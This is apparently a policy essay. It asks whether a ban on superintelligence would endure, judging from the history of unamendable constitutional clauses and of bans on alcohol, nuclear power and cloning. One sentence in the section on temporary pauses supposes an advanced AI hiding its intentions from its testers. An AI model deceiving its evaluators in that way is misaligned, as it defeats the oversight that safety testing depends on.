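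If how often a country amends its constitution depends more on habit than on the required majority, drafters who raise that majority from three fifths to three quarters may gain less protection than they expect. A country that amends every year or two will probably still get the votes, while one that rarely amends will leave even a weakly protected clause alone.

Their measure is flawed, though, because countries often keep their amendment rules when they adopt a new constitution, so a low amendment rate under the old one may reflect strict rules as much as habit. The American case is odder still, because the estimate of American habits is based on the Articles of Confederation, which were never amended, as *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out. The unanimity rule in the Articles could explain that on its own.

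George Tsebelis, a political scientist, argues that formal rules matter. He looks only at democracies, where politicians can be expected to follow the rules, and gives more weight to significant amendments than to minor ones. *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* (Garoupa and Botelho, 2021) summarizes his finding that strict rules make significant amendments rare, while loose rules only allow them, so some countries with loose rules amend their constitutions often and others hardly at all. Repealing a ban on superintelligence would be a significant amendment, so Tsebelis's result is the more relevant one for a ban. It suggests that high thresholds offer some protection.

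Garoupa and Botelho also compared the available indices of amendment difficulty, using 37 countries in and around the European Union. The indices agreed less than the researchers had expected, and Garoupa and Botelho suggest that scholars may have been measuring different things under the same name. They then tested whether countries with an easy amendment procedure make up for it by placing more subjects beyond amendment, and found no such pattern. Germany and Cyprus have demanding procedures and extensive limits on what can be amended, while Denmark has little of either.

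### How common entrenched clauses are

Most constitutions make some of their provisions harder to amend than the rest, or impossible to amend. In *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, Hein calls the clauses that do this "entrenchment clauses". His dataset covers 860 national constitutions from 1776 to 2015, and about four in five of those in force at the end of 2015 had at least one such clause. That count includes even clauses that apply only for a few years or during a war or state of emergency.

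Strict unamendability is less common. Of the 57 constitutions then in force in Europe and post-Soviet Central Asia, 16 only made some subjects unamendable, 19 only made some subjects harder to amend than others, and three did both, so a third had an unamendable clause.

Most of these clauses protect the basic features of a constitutional state. In Europe, drafters have most often made the republican form of government unamendable. They have also protected democracy, fundamental rights and the independence of the courts, and occasionally more specific policies, but a ban on a technology would still be unusual. Evidence about the survival of republics may not apply to a ban on a machine that nobody has built, because such a ban creates far fewer offices, parties and voters with an interest in keeping it than a republic does.

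### How courts have used the clauses

Hein studied 114 decisions that European courts made on constitutional amendments between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, about a quarter, judges cited an entrenchment clause to strike down an amendment. Most of those rulings came from Central and Eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Hein judges that only about a third of the 28 helped to protect democracy, rights or the rule of law. He thinks the majority restricted democratic self-government without good reason, and he concludes that entrenchment clauses are not an effective way for democracies to defend themselves.

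Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* examined a larger sample, 153 decisions from the same period, and found a similar result. Courts mostly left amendments alone, but when they struck one down, the ruling more often harmed democracy than protected it. The level of democracy, the politicization of judicial appointments and the number of competing parties explained most of the pattern. Entrenchment clauses made intervention more likely because they usually gave claimants and judges the grounds for reviewing an amendment.

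The 28 rulings matter more for a ban's durability than Hein's verdict on them, because a court can block a democratic majority even when it is wrong to do so. Campaigners who want a permanent ban might be content with that. But the rulings also depended on who appointed the judges and how strong the parties were, and a clause cannot determine either for future decades.

### Whether entrenchment causes survival

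None of these studies shows that entrenching a clause makes it last longer, because drafters choose what to entrench for reasons that also affect how long it lasts. They may protect a principle that has already won, such as a republic after the monarchists have lost. The clause will then probably survive, but the republic might have survived without it. Drafters may also protect what they expect their opponents to attack. Entrenched clauses could then fail more often than ordinary ones even if entrenchment helped every one of them. A superintelligence ban would be closer to this second case, since its supporters expect pressure to repeal it and want it to be permanent for that reason.

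Court records also miss cases where a clause deters politicians from proposing an amendment at all. No court rules on an amendment that was never proposed, so these successes don't appear in Hein's data. Data on how long constitutions last can also miss failures. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as lasting until a country formally replaces or suspends it, and they acknowledge that this may be too formal when a constitution has stopped working in practice. By that standard, a ban that nobody enforced would still count as having lasted.

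A better test would follow individual clauses from adoption to repeal and compare protected clauses with similar unprotected ones in the same country. The 2007 lifespan model measured how easy each constitution was to amend as a whole and had no separate variable for unamendable clauses, so it cannot be used to estimate whether an unamendable ban would outlast an ordinary clause in the same constitution.

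## What happened to clauses declared unamendable

Unamendable clauses have lasted best when they protected broad principles that few politicians wanted to abolish, and when an independent court enforced them. Clauses that fixed an economic policy or kept former presidents out of office have done worse. These cases are too few to give a survival rate, but unlike figures on whole constitutions, they show how a clause survives or fails once powerful people want to get around it.

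### Germany

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law prohibits any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, these are democracy, the rule of law, the social state, republican government, federalism and the core of basic rights that human dignity requires. The drafters wrote the clause in 1949, after the Nazis had dismantled the Weimar Republic partly by legal means. The court enforces the clause, and its main rulings on the clause have concerned surveillance and European integration.

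In 1967, the West German government proposed an amendment that would let the state intercept people's mail and phone calls without telling them afterwards. It wanted German law to replace the surveillance powers that the United States, Britain and France still held in the country. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in December 1970. It struck down only the part of the accompanying statute that barred telling people even when this would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Klass and Others v. Germany*. The vote was five to three, according to a translation from Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, and the dissenters thought Article 79(3) made the amendment void. Theirs was the court's first dissenting opinion, according to its *Milestones in the history of the Federal Constitutional Court*.

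The court took a similar approach to a 1998 constitutional amendment that let the police bug the homes of people suspected of serious crimes. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* upheld the amendment, but only by reading extra limits into it. The police may not listen in on the core of private life, such as intimate talk with family, and must stop and delete the recording if they do so by accident. The court found that much of the statute implementing the amendment did not meet these limits, and gave parliament until June 2005 to correct it. Two justices, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, objected that the majority had rewritten the amendment to save it. They thought the court should take an amendment literally and strike it down if it breached Article 79(3), because the clause was meant to prevent a "gradual chipping away"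 at the constitution.

The 2009 judgment was about the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers. The court allowed Germany to ratify it once parliament had secured a larger role for itself in EU decisions. It also claimed the power to declare EU law inapplicable in Germany if that law violated the principles in Article 79(3). But it left open whether those principles would bind the German people if they adopted a new constitution.

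In each of these rulings, the government got most of what it wanted. Still, because of the clause, German police work under limits that the 1998 amendment did not spell out. But the clause has never been tested by a government with a two-thirds majority that wanted to end democracy or federalism. Germany's experience is therefore good evidence that a clause can restrain a government that accepts its principles, but much weaker evidence about governments that reject them. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (Suteu 2024) suggests that the rise of the far-right AfD may yet test Germany's constitutional defences.

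### The Czech ruling of 2009

The Czech constitution prohibits changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. According to *The Eternity Clause* (Preuss, 2019), most Czech legal scholars in the 1990s probably saw this clause as a political appeal rather than enforceable law.

The Czech government lost a confidence vote in March 2009, and the main parties wanted an early election. The constitution allowed one only after a slow procedure, such as three failed attempts to form a government. Parliament instead passed a one-off constitutional act that cut short its own term. Suteu reports votes of 172 to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the Senate. Politicians had used the same shortcut in 1998 without a court challenge.

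This time an MP, Miloš Melčák, complained that the act cut short the four-year term he had been elected to. The Constitutional Court first postponed the election while it considered his case. President Václav Klaus called this "activist and unprecedented", according to Respekt's *Today's news*. Radio Prague's *Elections in doubt after shock Constitutional Court announcement* reports that party leaders vowed to do everything possible to hold the election in October anyway.

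On 10 September 2009, the Czech Constitutional Court annulled the act, writing that the unamendable clause was "not a mere slogan or proclamation". Its judgment, *Pl. ÚS 27/09*, explains that parliament may change the constitution's general rules but may not suspend them for a single occasion, except in extreme circumstances such as war. Parliament had also changed the length of the term after people had voted.

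Some members of parliament considered a resolution declaring that the court had exceeded its powers, but the politicians obeyed. That same month they passed a general amendment that lets three fifths of the lower house dissolve it. They then decided not to use the amendment, because the Social Democrats said they feared another challenge. The election took place on schedule in 2010.

The clause held, but it may not have protected anything important. Suteu doubts that Czech democracy was in danger, since parliament was shortening its own term rather than extending it. The delay may also have changed the election result by hurting the Social Democrats, who had been leading in the polls, and giving new parties time to grow. Jan Musil, a dissenting judge, warned that lawyers would end up using vague terms to decide what was good for the country.

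The court has since become more cautious. In 2013 it refused to review a controversial presidential amnesty, although senators relied on the reasoning in Melčák's case. Preuss thinks the 2009 ruling now looks more like an eccentricity than a guide to the court's future decisions.

### Portugal

Portugal adopted its 1976 constitution two years after a revolution ended its dictatorship. The encyclopedia entry *Constitution of Portugal* notes that the constitution set out "to ensure the transition to socialism". One constitutional article listed matters that no revision could change. These included principles of government, such as the republic and the separation of church and state, but also economic planning and collective ownership of the main means of production. Another article declared that the nationalisations carried out since the revolution were irreversible.

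These economic clauses soon lost most of their practical effect, as governments left many of them unimplemented. In 1982, opponents of the clauses still lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change them, so that year's revision dealt with political institutions instead. By 1989, the two largest parties, which together had enough votes, had agreed to change the economic clauses. They used the two-step repeal that legal theorists had long debated, changing the list of unamendable matters itself and removing the protection for collective ownership.

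Portugal's current constitution still has an article on matters that revisions must respect. It also has one on the "reprivatisation of property nationalised after 25 April 1974", according to the Cyber Policy Portal's list of articles. The preamble still refers to opening up "a path towards a socialist society", according to the Constitute Project's *Portugal 1976 (rev. 2005)*. Politicians did not need to delete that phrase because it did not stop them from doing anything.

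Portugal's principles of government survived the revision, but the economic policies on the same unamendable list did not. Both had the same formal protection in the same constitution and under the same courts, so the comparison is unusually direct. The list probably delayed the change, but much of that delay came from the two-thirds majority requirement, which would have applied to an ordinary clause too.

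### Honduras

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and declared that limit unamendable. It went further than most such constitutions, since any official who proposed lifting the limit would immediately lose office and could not hold another for ten years. After long periods of dictatorship and military rule, the drafters wanted to stop presidents from extending their time in power.

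In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a non-binding poll on whether to hold a vote about calling a constituent assembly. His opponents said he wanted a new constitution so that he could run again, which he denied. The Supreme Court ordered his arrest. On the morning of the poll, soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica, although the constitution also prohibited expelling Hondurans. The ban on re-election remained in force after this coup by its defenders.

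The ban on presidential re-election lasted only six more years. In 2012, Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president of Honduras in 2014. In April 2015, the chamber, with new members, ruled that the ban could not be applied because it violated politicians' rights, including freedom of expression and political participation. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

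The Honduran ban concerned the form of government, not economic policy, and it still didn't last, so protecting a principle of government is clearly not enough to make a clause permanent. The constitution forbade Congress to remove the ban, but the ban's opponents changed who sat on the court, and the court then removed it without an amendment.

### Two laws meant to last forever

The oldest of these cases lasted the longest. In 1665, Frederick III of Denmark and Norway issued the King's Law, which gave the monarch absolute power. Its preamble declared it irrefutable and valid for all time, and the king could change any law except this one. Norway abandoned it in 1814, when Denmark had to cede the country and a Norwegian assembly wrote a constitution. In Denmark, Frederick VII gave up absolute rule in 1848 under pressure from liberals, as revolutions spread across Europe, and signed a constitution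 the next year.

The King's Law failed only by its own standard of permanence. It lasted 183 years, and most people who want a ban on superintelligence would be delighted if the ban lasted that long. But the King's Law gave power to the only person who could abolish it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would take a power away from the governments that have to keep it in force.

The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which the philosopher John Locke helped write in 1669, had no such support. They were to be the English colony's "sacred and unalterable form and rule of government" forever, and would have given it a hereditary nobility. The colony's owners in England revised the text within a year and had issued three more versions by 1698. The settlers' assembly never accepted any version. In 1719, settlers in the south of the colony overthrew the owners' government.

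### Suteu's doubts and a reply

Drafters often choose unamendable clauses when a country is coming out of war or dictatorship. Suteu (2017) explains in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* that each side wants a guarantee that the others will not undo a hard-won settlement. The clauses may therefore protect term limits, the country's borders, or the place of religion. But they can do little against force. Ukraine's constitution prohibited any amendment that would violate the country's territorial indivisibility, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

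In later work, Suteu warns that the clauses can also harm the democracy they are meant to protect. She argues that they are most open to misuse in fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt them. In Turkey, secularism and the unity of the state are unamendable. By one count she cites, Turkey banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019, either for Kurdish separatism or for promoting political Islam. One of them, the Islamist Welfare Party, had become the country's most electorally significant party. President Erdoğan's AKP, which also has Islamist roots, has nonetheless governed since 2003. Suteu suggests that the constitution may have helped to politicise religion by leaving no room to contest the relationship between religion and the state.

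She also describes Hungary after 2010, when Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution to strengthen its hold on power. Some lawyers hoped the Constitutional Court would start striking down amendments to "prevent, delay, or at least signal" the takeover. The government soon curbed the court's powers, and those hopes came to nothing.

Still, even an unamendable clause that eventually fails can be useful if it slows its opponents down or forces them to act openly, which is a reasonable reply to Suteu. For example, Preuss cites the lawyers Gregory Fox and Georg Nolte, who speculated that if the Weimar constitution had had such a clause, Hitler would have had to violate it openly and might have failed. This seems doubtful, because the Nazis were already arresting opposition deputies before parliament voted Hitler dictatorial powers in March 1933, and people who tolerated that might well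 have tolerated one more violation.

There is better evidence that these clauses can delay change. The Czech ruling postponed an election by about seven months, and Portugal's economic clauses stayed in the text for 13 years. A similar delay in repealing a ban on superintelligence could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. The evidence that these clauses draw public attention to attempts to change them is more mixed, because opponents attract attention only if they have to act conspicuously. Portugal's parliament had to hold an open vote, but in Honduras a few judges were enough. The public might notice even less if a government weakened an AI ban by redefining superintelligence in technical regulations.

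### What the surviving clauses have in common

Courts in Germany and the Czech Republic were willing to enforce unamendable clauses, and politicians obeyed the courts. The courts' independence mattered more than their formal powers. The Honduran court also defended an unamendable ban on presidential re-election in 2009, but it set the ban aside in 2015.

The protected principles were also broad enough for judges to interpret them flexibly. German judges could allow the police to bug homes while protecting human dignity, because dignity does not require a fixed list of police powers. Governments in both countries also had a lawful way to get most of what they wanted, so obeying the clause never required them to give up something they badly wanted. The Germans got surveillance with safeguards, and the Czechs got a simpler way to call early elections, though they didn't use it at once.

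Most importantly, few people with power opposed the principles themselves. Preuss concludes that the Czech clause is safe only while most of the political elite and the public share its values. He quotes the Czech lawyer Zdeněk Kühn, who points out that judges can go only as far as their society allows. In Kühn's example, the U.S. Supreme Court could hardly have struck down racial segregation at the end of the nineteenth century, because most people and the whole political elite would have refused to accept the ruling.

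If Preuss is right, an unamendable clause is most reliable when there is the least pressure to repeal it. It can still help against a temporary majority, or against politicians who accept a principle in general but want an exception for themselves, as in the Czech case. It would help much less if most voters, companies and generals came to think their country needed superintelligence.

### Protecting a principle and protecting a policy

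Preuss distinguishes the Czech clause from rules "like the prohibition of smoking or the abolition of the death sentence", which have clear legal consequences. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to a smoking ban because it would prohibit a particular activity, whereas most unamendable clauses protect the way a country is governed.

Judges would find it harder to approve a superintelligence project under a clause that specifically forbids all such projects than under one that protects human dignity. But a ban with no exceptions leaves judges no compromise to offer a government determined to go ahead. That government would have to obey, openly break the constitution, or find judges who would read the ban differently.

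Countries have only occasionally made policies unamendable, and the results are discouraging. Portugal's economic clauses are the closest parallel, because they also restricted what a government could do with its economy. Governments ignored many of them while they were in force, and repealed them once they had enough votes. Delaware's 1776 constitution listed a ban on importing slaves among the provisions that were never to be violated. The state replaced that constitution in 1792, and slavery remained legal there until 1865.

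In 2008, Turkey's parliament amended the constitution to let women wear headscarves at universities. The Constitutional Court struck the amendment down because it violated the constitution's unamendable principle of secularism. The ruling protected a specific policy against a large majority in parliament, which is the kind of protection supporters of an AI ban would hope for. But from 2010, the higher education authorities stopped enforcing the headscarf ban, and women began to wear headscarves at universities without a constitutional amendment.

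An AI ban would probably be harder to keep than any of these. If AI becomes more useful and cheaper to build, companies and governments will have more to gain from abandoning the ban each year. The incentive to abandon federalism in Germany does not grow in the same way. An AI ban would also be harder to enforce. The Czech court could stop an unconstitutional election by annulling one act, but no court could stop a secret AI project until inspectors had found it.

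Supporters could try to avoid these problems by entrenching a principle instead, such as the right of people to govern themselves. The German rulings give this idea some support. The Basic Law's protection of the home was originally aimed at officials who entered in person, and the court extended it to listening devices that can work from outside. Judges could similarly adapt a principle as AI changes, whereas a technical definition in an unamendable ban would stay fixed. Campaigners could also draw on the Lisbon judgment, which held that joining a European federation would involve an "irrevocable transfer of sovereignty to a new subject", which Germany's institutions could not make without a direct decision by the people. They could argue that building a machine nobody can control would be an irrevocable transfer too.

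A principle of this kind would have a better chance of lasting than a ban, but it might not prevent superintelligence. When the German court applied human dignity to surveillance, it allowed the technology under strict conditions. A court asked to protect self-government from AI could easily do the same, and let a company build a superintelligence once the government had certified that people could control it. The principle would survive, but it would protect people only if the certification was correct.

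## What happened to legal bans on substances and technologies

Bans on substances and technologies have tended to last when few people wanted the banned thing or when it was easy to replace. Putting the ban in a constitution has usually made less difference. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment and repealed the ban within 14 years, while Austria banned nuclear power by ordinary statute after an almost tied referendum and has never lifted the ban. But in Palau, a small Pacific island nation, a strict voting rule kept a ban in place for about ten years against the wishes of a majority of voters and the US government.

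### Alcohol in the United States

The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, is the only amendment to the US Constitution that has been repealed. It began with broad support. The House passed it by 282 votes to 128, three quarters of the states ratified it in little more than a year, and it took effect in January 1920. By then a majority of states had bans of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023). The new federal income tax had also made it easier for the government to do without alcohol taxes.

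Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking at first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level. It then rose to between 60% and 70% within several years and stayed there immediately after repeal. A lasting cut of a third might count as a success for public health, but a ban on superintelligence that stopped only a third of projects would have failed.

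Enforcement was weak partly because the amendment depended on governments that did not want to pay for it. Fewer than half the states funded their own enforcement, and poorly paid federal agents took bribes, according to Part 2 of the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition* (2023). In *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, García‐Jimeno (2016) attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to enforcement. He used a model, fitted to data from American cities, in which voters revise their beliefs about Prohibition as they see its effect on crime. As voters learned of this effect, local police enforced the law less, and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its former size.

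Senator Morris Sheppard, who had introduced the Prohibition amendment, said in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Time's *Prohibition* recalled the boast three years later, when his state of Texas voted for repeal. Nearly 21 million people across the country voted on the question in 1933, and 73% favoured repeal, according to EBSCO's *Twenty-first Amendment*. Thirteen of the 48 states could have blocked the repeal amendment, but 36 ratified it in less than ten months.

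Congress had made repeal easier by sending the amendment to specially elected state conventions. It may have wanted to avoid the state legislatures, where the temperance lobby was still powerful, according to Part 3 of the same series. Congress had also begun to weaken the ban before the states finished voting. The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and a 1919 statute had set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 Congress changed that definition by a simple majority, passing a statute that legalised beer and light wine of up to 3.2%. Americans could therefore lawfully buy beer eight months before the constitutional ban ended.

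Historians disagree about why support collapsed. *Alcohol as cultural asset* argues that the Depression, rather than crime, ended Prohibition, because the government needed the tax revenue. This helps explain why repeal came so quickly after 1930, but not why enforcement had already weakened during the prosperous 1920s. A government in a recession would be tempted to repeal an AI ban for the growth and tax revenue the industry could bring, especially if enforcement was already expensive and unpopular.

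Some local alcohol bans outlived national Prohibition. Mississippi stayed dry until 1966, and Arkansas let local areas vote to prohibit sales, a system that had lasted more than eight decades when the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions* described it. Two groups often oppose legalization in the dry counties, although they rarely campaign together, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (2020). Economists call them "bootleggers and Baptists": people who profit from a ban and people who support it on moral grounds. In Arkansas, the first group includes liquor stores just across the county line, which would lose customers if the ban ended. This functional entrenchment works because drinkers can get around the ban with little more than a short drive. A national AI ban might last for the same reason if companies could use systems built abroad, but it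 would then do little to prevent superintelligence.

### Palau's nuclear-free constitution

Palau's constitution prohibits the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear power plants and their waste, unless three quarters of voters approve in a referendum on that specific question. The drafting committee called the environment a public trust for all citizens, "living and yet unborn".

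The United States then governed Palau under a United Nations trusteeship and wanted military rights there after independence. In March 1979 its negotiator cabled the drafters to warn that the clause might stop American warships from passing through, and urged them to drop it. They kept it, and 92% of voters approved the constitution that July. The United States then offered a treaty called the Compact of Free Association. Palau would get about $428 million over 15 years, nearly $30,000 per person, and the United States could use a third of the territory for military purposes for 50 years, according to the United Nations' *The Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands (Micronesia)* (1993).

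Palauans voted on the Compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Support ranged from about 60% to 73%, a clear majority each time but short of the level required for approval. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights group, reports that everyone its observers spoke to at one of these votes had felt under great pressure. British banks were also suing Palau's government over a $38 million power plant, so the government would have had a strong reason to want the American money.

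After 72% voted in favour in February 1986, President Lazarus Salii certified the result and sent the Compact to Washington. His government argued that the 75% rule did not apply, because the revised text promised that the United States would not use or store nuclear weapons in Palau. But the text also let American ships and aircraft that could carry such weapons operate there, without confirming whether they had any on board. Palau's highest court ruled in September that this still amounted to use and storage, so the Compact was invalid. The judges observed that nuclear powers describe the main purpose of their weapons as deterrence, which does not require firing them. The opinion is enclosed in *Communication from Ms. Anne E. Simon* (1986), a letter from one of the challengers' lawyers.

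The government then tried to change the rule. In August 1987, 73% of voters approved an amendment that lowered the threshold to a simple majority, and 73% approved the Compact later that month. Opponents sued, withdrew their case amid outbreaks of violence, and then returned to court. In April 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment process was invalid, so the Compact failed again.

But the 75% rule was less strongly protected than the ban itself, which made a two-step repeal possible, as in Portugal in 1989. The Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* shows that a constitutional amendment needs only a majority of the votes cast, plus approval in three quarters of the states. The drafters had even included a provision on amendments to reconcile the constitution with the Compact. In November 1992, voters used the ordinary amendment procedure to exempt the Compact from the 75%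 rule, and a year later they approved the Compact with about 68% of the vote.

Still, the rule delayed the Compact by more than ten years after a majority first voted for it, despite pressure from the United States, which was paying most of Palau's bills. It also gave Palau bargaining power. The United States added the promise about nuclear weapons in 1986 and offered more aid in 1989. The 1992 amendment covers only the Compact, and only while the conflict with the constitution continues. The 75% rule still applies to nuclear power plants and to any other country's weapons.

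For supporters of an AI ban, this is the most encouraging of the constitutional cases. A high threshold can hold even when most voters want an exception, as long as courts enforce it and amending the constitution is at least as hard as meeting the threshold.

### Nuclear power in Austria

Austria's ban on nuclear power started with much weaker support than Prohibition. The government had built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, and put its opening to a referendum on 5 November 1978. The governing Social Democrats backed the plant, but the opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support the year before, according to the Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, on a turnout that Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* puts at 64.1%. Parliament then banned nuclear power by ordinary statute in December.

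The ban destroyed the value of a finished plant. Its owner claimed 7.2 billion schillings in compensation, but the Constitutional Court found that the ban did not violate property rights (ruling on the legal database Jusline). According to the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, supporters of nuclear power kept trying to overturn the referendum result until the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and opposition to nuclear power has been at 85% to 90% since then. The owners had already agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985. By then they had spent 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*.

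So the law survived without special protection through the years when it was most at risk. Soon after the referendum, the People's Party proposed giving it constitutional rank, according to a motion published by the Austrian Parliament, but this didn't happen until 1999. The *Federal Constitutional Act for a Nonnuclear Austria* (1999) prohibits nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons. By then almost nobody in Austrian politics wanted either, so the Act's survival is poor evidence that constitutional protection works.

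Austria's anti-nuclear consensus seems to have held. In July 2025, parliament debated a petition with 105,955 signatures against presenting nuclear power as green. A People's Party member restated the country's position as "no to nuclear power", according to the Austrian Parliament (2025). A Green member spoke of parliament's broad anti-nuclear consensus, but also accused another member of repeating the nuclear lobby's myths.

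Austria could live with its ban because it gets most of its electricity from rivers and can import more from neighbours, some of which use nuclear power. The plant's owners were also mostly public utilities that could produce electricity in other ways. The companies that build frontier AI are private, much richer, and have no comparable business to fall back on. Austrians also got what they had voted for even though other countries kept using nuclear power. The Austrian Parliament's *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* counts 412 reactors operating in 31 countries and 63 more under construction. A country that banned superintelligence, however, would gain little safety if other countries built it.

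### Germany and the return of nuclear power

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the usual example of a temporary measure that became permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel put a three-month hold on a recent decision to let reactors run longer, and the oldest reactors went offline. In June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close all the country's reactors by 2022. The last three shut down in April 2023, slightly late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

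The law is an ordinary statute that a majority could repeal, but bringing back the reactors would be much harder because their owners have begun dismantling them and have shown little interest in running them again. The dismantling works like the gravel path in Posner and Vermeule's imaginary park.

Other European countries have also reconsidered their bans on nuclear power. Belgium passed a law in 2003 that banned new reactors and set closing dates for existing ones, then repealed those rules in May 2025. Swiss voters banned new nuclear plants in 2017, and in August 2025 their government proposed lifting the ban. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, but by 2025 the government was drafting legislation to bring it back. The main reasons were energy security, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the wish to cut carbon emissions. The alternatives to nuclear power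 had become more expensive or less attractive, so these countries could reconsider without deciding that their old fears were wrong. The same could happen in a country that banned advanced AI while its rivals grew richer from using it.

### Cloning and embryo research

Bans on cloning people have been more stable. Many countries adopted one after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Very few people want to clone themselves or a relative, and most couples who want a child can use other fertility treatments. Cloned animals often die young or are born with defects, so cloning a person would risk obvious harm to the child.

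Governments have been quicker to loosen rules on related techniques that patients or researchers wanted. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 but in 2006 allowed scientists to clone embryos for research. Britain has kept its ban on cloned babies, but in 2015 it legalised a treatment that combines DNA from three people to prevent inherited disease.

Switzerland is a closer comparison because it put several of these limits in one article of its constitution in 1992. The article banned cloning and genetic changes to embryos. It also let doctors develop only as many embryos outside the body as they could implant immediately, which made screening embryos for disease impractical. In 2004, voters approved a law that let researchers take stem cells from surplus embryos. In 2015, 62% of voters approved an amendment to the article that let doctors create as many embryos as a treatment required.

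The ban on cloning in the same article remained. As with Portugal's list of unamendable matters, provisions with the same legal protection fared differently because people wanted to change only some of them. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disease had a sympathetic case for embryo screening, and some were already travelling abroad for it, but no similar group was asking for cloning.

Advanced AI is probably closer to embryo screening in this respect. Patients might want powerful AI that could find cures, and governments could respond by allowing more capable medical systems while formally keeping a ban on "superintelligence". That might be harmless if the permitted systems were safe, but it would give developers a respectable reason to build systems close to the limit.

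### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

Some opponents of an AI pause worry that it would last too long. They point out that governments have either lifted moratoria on technology fairly quickly or turned them into indefinite bans. Scientists soon ended their 1974 pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for example, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, then resumed it in 2017. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning tests above ground, and bans on human cloning have no end in sight.

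On this view, governments would extend an AI pause by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially if it could hide its intentions from the people testing it, so a pause that required proof might continue for decades. Computer chips would improve in the meantime, so ending the pause could produce a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would give governments another reason to wait. People who feared for their jobs might also defend the pause after its original supporters were satisfied.

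The safety argument is plausible. Biologists could end the 1974 pause because they agreed on ways to contain the organisms they were studying, and they could relax the rules as experiments went well. There is no equivalent agreement on how to contain a superintelligence. But the other cases are weaker evidence that pauses are extended by default than they seem. Germany followed its three-month moratorium with a new law, which parliament passed by a large majority, and an earlier government had already adopted a phase-out in 2002. The nuclear test moratorium broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and governments had to negotiate the treaty afterwards.

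In 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. It expired on schedule, and in 2003, 58% of voters rejected a proposal to renew it. Governments can also reinstate a moratorium after lifting it, as the United States did in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous virus research.

The division into short pauses and indefinite bans also leaves out bans that governments adopted as permanent and later repealed, such as Prohibition and Belgium's nuclear law. These repealed bans matter more for judging how long an AI ban would last, because a ban can look settled for 20 years before a war or recession changes what voters want.

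Governments seem most likely to extend a ban when few people are waiting for it to end, as with cloning, or when a new disaster strengthens support for it, as in Germany. Companies, investors and armed forces would be waiting for an AI pause to end, so they would probably oppose an extension, though they might not succeed in blocking it while safety remained unproven.

### Why some bans lasted

The table compares the main cases. The judgments about demand and substitutes are rough, and several of them changed over time.

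| Ban | Legal form | Demand for the banned thing | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States, 1920 | Constitutional amendment | Very high | Few that drinkers accepted | Repealed in 1933 |
| Nuclear weapons, Palau, 1981 | Constitutional 75% rule | High, mainly from the United States | Little to replace American aid | Exemption in 1992, otherwise in force |
| Nuclear power, Austria, 1978 | Statute, then constitutional law | Low after 1986 | Hydropower and imports | In force |
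| Nuclear power, Belgium, 2003 | Statute | Rose after 2022 | Gas, which became costly | Repealed in 2025 |
| Embryo limit, Switzerland, 1992 | Constitution | High among some couples | Treatment abroad | Loosened in 2015 |
| Human cloning, many countries | Mostly statutes | Very low | Other fertility treatments | In force |

Demand for the banned thing and the availability of substitutes explain most of the outcomes. The two are hard to separate, because people want a banned thing less when they have a substitute. Legal form explains much less, since constitutional bans and ordinary statutes both include some that failed and some that survived.

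Outside pressure mattered most in Palau, where the main demand for an exception came from another country. Austria faced nothing similar, since its neighbours did not need it to have reactors. A country that banned advanced AI could face similar pressure to Palau if a more powerful ally wanted to build data centers there, along with the fear that a rival might get ahead. That fear has also led governments to abandon some weapons bans.

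Visible harm can strengthen or weaken a ban, depending on what people blame for it. Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear power look dangerous and strengthened bans on it. Austrians learned from Chernobyl without having an accident at home. During Prohibition, gang violence and police raids made the ban itself look dangerous. A serious but limited AI accident might strengthen an AI ban. Supporters could not count on the disaster they fear most to have that effect, because people might be unable to reimpose a ban after losing control of a superintelligence.

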